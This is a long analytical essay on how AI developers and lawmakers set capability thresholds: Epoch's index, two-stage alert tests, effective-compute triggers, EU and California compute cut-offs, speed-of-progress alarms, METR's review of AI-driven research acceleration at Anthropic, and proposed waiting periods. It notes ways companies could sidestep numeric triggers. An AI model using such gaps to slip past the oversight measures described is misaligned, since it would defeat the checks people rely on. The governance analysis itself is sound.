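The parameter a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a difficulty D of 150 and a at 0.1, models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 would score 27%, 50% and 73%. Epoch fits all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they have few benchmarks in common. It can also replace benchmarks as they become too easy. Unlike perplexity, the index includes gains from reasoning, and outsiders can check many of its inputs.

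GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch also calculates the index for particular subjects. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's subject scores is three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1. For a limit tied to hacking, a company would probably care more about software than mathematics, which would put Fable 5.1 closer to the limit than Astra.

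The index has no unit, so a limit of 170 would mean nothing by itself. Someone would have to work out which abilities appear around that point, as Pachocki tried to do for perplexity. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

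The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR used in a November report on the company. Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to a measure like perplexity, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a concrete metric for shared limits. Anthropic's private index would be an obvious candidate. If OpenAI insisted on perplexity and Anthropic on an index, they could both promise to stop at a limit and still disagree about which model had reached it.

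### From general ability to particular harms

A limit on general capability can replace limits on named dangerous abilities only if general capability predicts those abilities. The evidence that it does is mostly about timing. Pachocki reports that strong cyber and mathematical abilities both appeared after perplexity fell below 0.8, and Mowshowitz dates the renewed progress in pretraining to GPT-5.3, the generation in which OpenAI first designated a model High in cyber. But OpenAI also improved its reasoning training and tools during this period, so the drop in perplexity may not fully explain the new abilities.

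Comparing Sol and Astra gives a more direct test. Astra is only 4 points ahead on the Epoch index, a seventh of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet it solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's hacking challenges, and OpenAI designated it Critical but Sol only High. Irregular's challenges may be at a level of difficulty where a small general improvement makes many of them solvable. If so, general ability does drive hacking ability, but so steeply that a limit would have to be accurate to within a few points to be useful.

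Astra's precautionary High rating in biology illustrates the opposite problem, because one general score cannot show that a model is more capable in cyber than in biology. Perplexity on company code is especially uninformative about biology, because a developer could remove every virology paper from the training data and the score would hardly change. That model would be much less useful to someone making a weapon, but it would reach the limit at about the same time as one trained on the papers.

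Like the Future of Life Institute's tiers, general scales are therefore better for deciding when to examine a model closely than for choosing its safeguards. Pachocki argues that unexpected abilities can appear between one model and the next, which is a good reason to set a point at which to stop and examine a model. Tests for named dangers cannot provide that point.

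## Alert thresholds and effective-compute triggers

A full test for a dangerous ability takes weeks of expert work, so no company can repeat it for every version of every model. Developers therefore tend to test in two stages. They frequently run quick, mostly automated tests, and if a result passes a preset alert threshold, they start a slower investigation with harder tasks and more experts. Only the investigation can change the model's designation.

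Suppose an investigation takes 30 staff-weeks and a quick test takes one. A company that produces 20 model versions in a year would need 600 staff-weeks to investigate them all. If only five versions set off the alert, testing all 20 and investigating those five takes 20 + 5 × 30 = 170 staff-weeks. A false alert wastes 30 staff-weeks, but if a dangerous model stays under the alert threshold, nobody looks more closely until the next round of tests. The threshold should therefore be set well below the capability level that calls for safeguards.

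In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind calls its first-stage tests "early warning evaluations". They cover specific threat scenarios and estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. The company sets its alert thresholds to show when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold therefore depends on the testing schedule as well as the danger, and a company that tests less often needs a lower one. Google can also base an alert on expert judgement instead of a score.

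In practice, the stages can overlap. When OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, it ran more evaluations before it confirmed the designation, but it had already applied most of the controls.

### How far below the threshold

The margin between an alert and the real threshold is easiest to express in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model with twice the computation and uses methods that need half as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

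Suppose the company's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and it retests after every 4-fold rise. A model may score just under the alert threshold in one round and set off the alert only in the next. Suppose the investigation then takes a month and the safeguards another three, while training continues. The testers may also have gotten less out of the model than an attacker could. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) explains that fine-tuning, better prompts and tools can improve a model substantially after training, so tests can significantly underestimate its capabilities. Suppose here that an attacker gets as much out of the model as the testers would from one with twice the effective compute.

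| What the margin must cover | If effective compute grows 15-fold a year | If it grows 300-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abilities the testers missed | 2 | 2 |
| Growth before the next test | 4 | 4 |
| Growth during a one-month investigation | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Growth while staff spend three months building safeguards | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole margin (the rows multiplied together) | About 20-fold | About 54-fold |

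At the slower rate, the alert has to go off at a twentieth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. Anthropic's abandoned 6-fold buffer was much narrower. Since the company tested after every 4-fold rise, growth between tests could leave a factor of only 1.5 for everything else, which is less than two months of growth at 15-fold a year.

A company that halts training as soon as the alert goes off needs a smaller margin than one that continues, because there is no growth while it investigates and builds protections. An 8-fold margin is then enough at either speed. Under Google's first framework, as METR quotes it, if a model reached the alert before the protections were ready, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison from 2025, still lists a pause as a possible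 part of Google's response. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes the response plan without mentioning a pause, although it still requires an acceptable residual risk before outside release.

A margin can also be too wide. A 20-fold margin equals about 13 months of growth in the first case, and for most of that time nearly every new version would trigger an alert and need investigation, so the low-effort tests would save hardly any work.

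The margin should also differ by domain. Google expects attackers to work harder than its own testers at getting dangerous help from its models, but it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does itself. It may therefore use evidence of its own research progress, as well as tests, to judge how close a model is to an AI research threshold. The margin for AI research can allow less for abilities that were missed, but it may need to allow more for growth, which automated research could speed up.

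To set an alert, the company has to convert the margin into a test score. Suppose a model at the real threshold would score 80%, and each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points. A 20-fold margin is 4.3 doublings, or about 22 points, so the company would set the alert at about 58%. This conversion depends on the assumed 5 points per doubling. If the score stays flat for several doublings and then jumps, as can happen when a model learns the last step of a task, the alert may come too late.

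### A template for smaller developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* applies the two-stage design to developers whose models are well behind the best. Full testing and stricter rules begin when any one of several conditions fails. The model must stay below a General Capability Threshold, set conservatively under the best early-2024 scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must also stay below Pre-Hazard Thresholds on easy-to-run tests of biology, hacking and AI research, and the developer must not have specially trained it on biological data.

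METR leaves the thresholds blank but gives scores for comparison. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73% and GPT-4o 57%. On a harder test, experts averaged 38%, o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o 20%. A developer that set its alert threshold just below the experts' score would leave almost no margin, because o1-preview was within 6 points of that score on the first test.

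General tests are a useful backstop because a generally strong model may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test. But a threshold tied to early 2024 catches more harmless models over time. Almost any serious developer would now exceed it, so the template would send nearly all of them to full testing. METR expects developers to update their thresholds. The safest way to do this would be to tie them to the strongest model that full tests have shown to be below the hazardous level. Raising them just because competitors have improved would be a mistake, since a model that can help make a weapon is no less dangerous when other models can too.

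Once the stricter rules apply, the developer must fully evaluate the first model over the alert threshold and any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and must do a full evaluation at least every six months. Before scaling up its training, it must also write a safety case, approved by a third party, showing how much further it can scale without crossing a threshold it has not prepared for. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development until it can.

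METR also asks developers to publish both the score below which they are confident that a model has not reached a dangerous ability and their best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. The gap between the two scores is the safety margin. Large companies could publish both scores for each of their tests with little effort, and outsiders could then judge whether the gap is wide enough.

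### After the alert

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level, consulting internal and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists mainly of safeguards, but it may instead include changing the alert threshold if the company concludes that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable.

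Raising an alert threshold is reasonable when a test has become too easy, because an alert that goes off for every model is uninformative. But the people who raise the threshold work for the company that wants to release the model, so the temptation to raise it is obvious. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the GovAI staff blog, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google could answer much of this objection by publishing the old threshold, the new one and the evidence that justified the change.

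An alert can also trigger preparation as well as more testing. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic set a checkpoint for AI research, the ability to do without help a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. As long as a model fell short of this, the company considered both of its AI research thresholds ruled out. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would test for the thresholds themselves and aim to have its stronger security standard in place or nearly so. Preparing early shortens the wait for safeguards and so reduces the margin needed.

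The checkpoint could not have lasted long. The time horizon on METR's tasks rose from between two and four hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. METR's 50% success rate is a lower bar than Anthropic's, but models were clearly moving quickly through the two-to-eight-hour range.

### Effective compute as a trigger

Google's alerts are designed to detect a particular dangerous ability, while Anthropic's first stage in 2025 measured general progress since the last full assessment. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests as the measure of whether a model was safe because they could miss new risks or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. A trigger based on progress can be set without knowing where the dangerous threshold lies, but it can only show that the last assessment is out of date.

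Anthropic measured growth in effective compute by model performance. If a new pretrained model did as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, effective compute had risen 4-fold. For example, if doubling the computation with the old methods adds 3 points to a score, a new model that scores 6 points higher has had a 4-fold rise, whether the company used more computation, better methods or both. Anthropic planned to track this on a mix of material, such as code and science, during pretraining, but called the method an open research question.

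In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic instead calculates effective compute by multiplying the inputs, so three times the computation and three times the efficiency give a 9-fold increase. The two calculations should agree, but they may not if the efficiency gain was measured on general text and the dangerous capability is coding.

All three companies first promised to retest after a certain rise, and all three have since replaced the number.

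| Company | First trigger | What its texts require now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Every 2-fold rise, including during training (December 2023) | Cheap automated tests backed by periodic deeper ones; since November 2026, a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release |
| Anthropic | Every 4-fold rise or three months (September 2023) | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus separate analyses of individual models that are significantly more capable or risky |
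| Google DeepMind | Every 6-fold rise or three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | A full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions if a material gain could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable |

The OpenAI promise comes from the company's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that staff would first fine-tune the model for dangerous abilities, so each doubling would take a good deal of work. In 2025, OpenAI said it was releasing models more often because advances in reasoning produced new abilities with less training, and that it needed tests that could keep up.

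Anthropic previously used an intermediate step of a 4-fold rise in effective compute or six months, as METR's template does. Its current policy has no compute trigger. When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

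The newer wording can catch improvements that the old numbers missed, but it is harder to enforce. An auditor with access to a company's records could have checked whether effective compute had risen 4-fold, whereas "significantly more capable" is open to dispute. A company could also evade a numerical threshold by stopping at 3.9-fold, and thezvi warned in 2023 that companies can satisfy safety requirements as check boxes without honouring their purpose. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with that by letting its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, order a full assessment at any time. The officer's judgement could add to the assessments the number required but not reduce them, which is better than relying on judgement alone.

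### How often a 4-fold trigger goes off

The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months between tests = 12 × ln(trigger) / ln(yearly growth)

Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows about 5-fold a year. Published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers disagree about what to include. For example, a small model that learns from a stronger model's answers needs far less computation to reach a given score, and analysts may or may not count this as algorithmic progress. Combined with the 5-fold growth in computation, these estimates imply that effective compute grows 15-fold to 300-fold a year.

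| Yearly growth in effective compute | 2-fold trigger | 4-fold trigger | 6-fold trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9-fold (Anthropic's illustration) | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 15-fold | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 300-fold | 1.5 months | 2.9 months | 3.8 months |

At the lower published rate, a 4-fold trigger goes off about every six months, so it adds little to a six-month schedule. At the higher rate, it goes off about every three months, and OpenAI's 2-fold trigger would go off about every six weeks. Anthropic had already found three months too short for careful work. Its 2025 policy aimed to finish each full assessment and the decision based on it within about a month, so assessments every three months would occupy staff for about a third of the year.

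A 20-fold disagreement about efficiency therefore changes the schedule only by a factor of about two. The trigger also goes off more often when progress speeds up, without any change to the policy. If automated research doubled the pace in Anthropic's illustration, from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, the 4-fold trigger would go off every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6.

But these are averages, and companies train models in large separate runs. If a new run uses ten times the effective compute of the last one, it passes the 4-fold mark partway through, and a company that tests only finished models will overshoot the mark by a factor of 2.5. OpenAI's first promise covered this case because it applied during training. Google DeepMind now checks model versions for material gains after a post-training run (the further training that follows pretraining), though it also says it manages risk on various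 versions throughout development.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two useful safeguards against overshooting a threshold. If a full assessment placed a model just below one, the Responsible Scaling Officer could require the next test before effective compute had risen 4-fold. While a model was waiting for the stronger security standard, Anthropic would not train another of equal or greater ability, and it would pause the pretraining run of any model that reached that level.

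### What the count leaves out

Compute triggers work best when progress comes from larger training runs, but it has not always done so. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, so a trigger based on compute alone would not have registered it as an advance. Effective-compute triggers, which also count algorithmic efficiency, help only if they include gains made after pretraining.

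Anthropic's measure of effective compute, as described in its 2025 policy, compared pretrained models, so it mostly missed gains from later training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost level on OpenAI's perplexity chart, so comparing their pretraining would probably show little rise in effective compute, despite the large gain in ability.

New tools, better scaffolding or longer reasoning can also make a model more capable after the developer has finished testing it. An attacker who runs the model a thousand times as long as the testers did may find abilities they never saw.

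Anthropic knew about this gap and used a time-based trigger to cover it. It required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, counted in calendar time because it had no better measure. The assessment had to include headroom, so staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in methods available to a moderately resourced group. They also informally forecast how much scores would rise before the next round. Anthropic admitted that estimating such effects was very difficult.

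Axios reported in August that OpenAI was adding alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, and stronger safeguards than before when it scales up post-training. The reviews that OpenAI announced in November take place when a model moves to a new stage, so they apply however the company improved it. But a model can become much more capable without moving to a new stage. A company could keep improving a model that its staff already use, and would need another trigger for retesting it. The amount of compute used in post-training would be a reasonable trigger, alongside a maximum time between tests and inexpensive tests of dangerous abilities.

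### Legal cut-offs

Governments use computation for a different purpose, to decide which developers and models a law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and then assess and reduce the model's risks, though it can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

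A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, although it is equally dangerous in both places. Legislators chose the two thresholds to cover different groups of companies. Computation is a good way to decide which companies a law covers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a small company can tell at once that the law does not apply to it. Tests of dangerous abilities would be a poor way to decide this, because a company would have to run them to find out whether it was required to.

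Unlike the companies' triggers, these cut-offs are fixed amounts of computation, not adjusted for efficiency. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a developer can match today's 10²⁵-operation model in two years with about 10²⁴ operations and stay under the European threshold. At 60-fold a year, it would need less than 2 × 10²³ after one year. Meanwhile, as training runs grow, the cut-offs will cover more models from companies that spend heavily, including some less capable than a rival's smaller model. Legislators will have to revise the numbers or rely more on powers such as the Commission's ability to designate individual models.

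OpenAI and Anthropic keep the legal categories separate from their own levels. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for the legal rules and calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. They are right to do so, because two models on the same side of a legal threshold can need very different safeguards.

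## Alarms set off by the speed of progress

A rate-of-change alarm goes off when a measure changes quickly, whatever its level. Alert thresholds and compute triggers go off when a measure reaches a fixed value, so they leave less time to build safeguards when models are improving faster. A company that needs a year to secure its model weights against a well-funded thief still needs a year if its models start to improve twice as fast.

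In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the general case for watching the speed of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment. In 2023, he saw little sense in a slowdown, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about AI risk by studying them.

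### Time to threshold and time to prepare

Suppose a measure such as the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, doubles every d months. The time left before it reaches a threshold is

time to threshold = d × log₂(threshold / current value)

If the threshold is eight times the current value, it is three doublings away. The table shows how much time a company has to spare if its safeguards take 12 months to build.

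| Doubling time | Time to threshold | Time to spare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| 5 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 3.5 months | 10.5 months | None; the safeguards are six weeks late |

These speeds are realistic. METR originally estimated a doubling every 7 months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post with updated figures, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, or 10-fold growth a year.

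A company can compensate for faster progress by setting its alert threshold lower, but it has to notice the change first. If progress speeds up and nobody lowers the threshold, the alert comes too late even though it works as designed.

### Jumps and doubling times

The simpler kind of alarm measures the jump since the last full assessment, in doublings:

jump = log₂(value now / value at the last assessment)

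If the last model a company assessed had a time horizon of 4 hours and its newest has one of 12 hours, the time horizon has grown by 1.6 doublings, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 1.5 doublings. The companies' old compute triggers worked the same way but used effective compute instead of time horizon.

The other kind takes account of how long the improvement took:

doubling time = months between the models / log₂(new value / old value)

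If going from 4 hours to 12 took six months, the doubling time is 3.8 months. An alarm set to go off below 3.5 months, half of METR's original figure, would not go off, but it would have if the same gain had taken five months. If the gain had taken two years, the doubling time would be 15 months, but the jump alarm would still go off, and should, because the last assessment would be just as far out of date. A company therefore needs the jump to decide when to retest a model and the doubling time to decide when to start building safeguards.

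Doubling times are hard to measure. In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had one of 320 minutes. That is 0.58 of a doubling in 109 days, or a doubling time of about 188 days. METR's fit to all its data since 2024 gives 89 days. An alarm for doubling times below 120 days would have gone off based on the fit, but not based on the two newest models.

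The error ranges of the two models overlap. Suppose each value could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which is optimistic given how wide METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was, and that the errors are unrelated. The true change between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could then be anything from a decline to a doubling every 55 days. With errors of that size, a tester comparing only two models could tell a 3.5-month doubling time from a 7-month one only if the models were about ten months apart. At the faster speed, nearly all of the warning time for the company in the table would have passed by then.

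Data from more models makes acceleration easier to detect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, some with steady growth and some with accelerating growth, to each of four capability measures and checked which best predicted data it had left out. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. This is a much better test than drawing a line between two points, but it came out in April 2026, more than a year after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. A company that waited for evidence this good would act late, so a rate alarm should start preparations on weaker evidence, as a precautionary designation does.

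An alarm based on a combined measure, such as an industry total, could also go off when none of the measure's parts has sped up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic made up more of it.

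### Two cases from cyber

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Neither model was designated High in cyber, so the threshold alone did not yet require further preparation. But the rise prompted OpenAI to begin planning and testing as though each new model could be High, and to announce a programme to give vetted defenders more access than ordinary users. Two months later, it designated GPT-5.3-Codex High.

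OpenAI could not have relied on this score as an alarm for long, because a model at 76% cannot gain another 49 points. The rise from 27% to 76% multiplied the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 8.6. Multiplying the odds by 8.6 again would raise the score only to 96%, so equally fast progress would look like a slowdown if measured in points. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on the puzzles than its predecessor, so an alarm based on them would not have gone off at the release where the designation changed.

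The UK AI Security Institute estimates how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7. For a danger three doublings away, this revision alone cut the expected warning from 24 months to 14, although no model had come closer to the danger. Newer models then exceeded both trends, which suggests that even 14 months was too long. An alarm can detect faster progress sooner if it also goes off whenever a new model lands well above the range that the current trend predicts, without waiting for a new trend estimate.

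### Thresholds that are themselves speeds

A speed can also be the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, can be met by a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company measures the pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

speed-up = points gained per year now / points gained per year in the earlier period

If the index rose 15 points a year in the earlier period and rises 28.5 a year now, the speed-up is 1.9. This figure depends on the earlier period, so that baseline has to stay fixed. If Anthropic moved it forward each year, a company that had doubled its pace and kept it there would soon show a speed-up of 1.

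Anthropic gave METR unusual access to check the figure. For 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, METR's staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table adds two of Anthropic's earlier estimates, as reported in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's alternative calculations come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

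| Estimate | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's index with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

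The threshold of 2 is inside most of these ranges, so it is unclear from the data whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had crossed it. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors much the same about the models it expected to build.

It also matters whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the 1.9 estimate, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7, which is below 2. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It adds that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check.

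Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates, with some saying in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because it relied on a small survey whose questions were too coarse.

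The amount of code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In July, METR (2026) published a note on what such a rise implies for research. One of its models, a standard formula from economics called Cobb–Douglas, combines coding with everything else a researcher does. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, then

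research output = √(coding output × other output)

and eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. This assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before. If half of the new code were padding, the result would be 2. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, says that the assumptions are his own and that others at METR disagree. Even if he is right about individual researchers, experiments also need computing power, so the company's overall progress could speed up by less.

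Anthropic's index measures the share of research work led by Claude, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models make the ratings, so an error in a model's judgement of research could affect both the index and the research. The share is also hard to convert into a speed. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest went on as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which the index would largely miss.

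A developer could define several levels of research speed-up, with boundaries at, for example, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the old pace. This would show gradual change better than a single threshold at 2. But METR's overall range, from 1.3 to 3, would put Anthropic anywhere from below the lowest level to the highest. With measurements this uncertain, the evidence can probably support only one early-warning level and one threshold.

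Anthropic already has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerns. METR's time horizons have recently been doubling in less time than that.

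Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He has a point, since an alarm would defeat its purpose if publicizing it showed competitors how to speed up, but regulators could still see the evidence in confidence.

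### Waiting periods and pacing laws

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed five principles for laws on frontier AI. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) has the fullest summary of the principles.

Three of them concern checking models. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees.

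The other two limit speed directly. A company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The authorities could also stop a company from training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security.

A waiting period slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, without anyone having to measure how fast it is going. During the wait, researchers can study the new model while capability research continues with older ones.

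Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. It will delay further if it is not satisfied by then. Smaller-scale research continues. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses any frontier-advancing model to make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety and security research.

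Two analyses estimate what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their broad agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
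| --- | --- | --- |
| Long wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland, 60 for Gould and Bostock) | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 126 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones | 37 days |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate | Not modelled |

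The gains are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Even the 60-day wait gains about four months, far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Lifland's figure for that wait is also generous because he assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

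The 14-day wait is still a useful trial, since Anthropic will learn how to run a delay before a law requires a longer one. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date or how the company separated capability research from exempt safety work. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month.

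annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a version that an auditor could check. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with the auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Further training of the same model could continue, because blocking it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

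The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid it by making many small improvements. It would work like the jump alarm, but trigger an automatic delay instead of a new assessment. Someone would still have to decide how large a jump is "substantial".

Amodei proposes an agency with the power to lengthen the wait. It would have an obvious reason to do so if research sped up further, but it would need data on unreleased models to detect the change. As thezvi points out, one could still argue from public models alone that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

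## What added detail costs the people who use it

Almost every finer design described above would add labels. Assessors have to spend time on each label and may disagree about it. Readers may not know what to do with it or how to compare it with another company's. A design can be easy in one of these respects and difficult in another. For example, marking a designation as precautionary takes a developer almost no extra time, while showing that its filters stop nearly all attacks takes hundreds of test attacks.

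The closest tested case is software security, where people have graded flaws on a detailed scale for years and researchers have checked how well they do it.

### Eight answers, one number, one word

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws, which helps organisations decide what to fix first. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions.

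| Question | Possible answers |
| --- | --- |
| From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Any network, a neighbouring network, the machine itself, physical contact |
| Does the attack depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low or high complexity |
| What access must the attacker already have? | None, low, high |
| Must another person do something, such as open a file? | No, yes |
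| Can the attack affect components beyond the flawed one's security scope? | Unchanged, changed |
| How badly does it harm confidentiality, integrity and availability? (three questions) | None, low, high |

Each answer stands for a fixed number. One flaw in the Chrome browser let attackers run their own code when someone opened a rigged PDF. They could reach it over any network, needed no special conditions or prior access, and needed the victim to open the file. The scope was unchanged, and the harm was high on all three counts. The formula gives

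impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The sum is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, from 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 High, and from 9.0 to 10 Critical, so this flaw is rated High.

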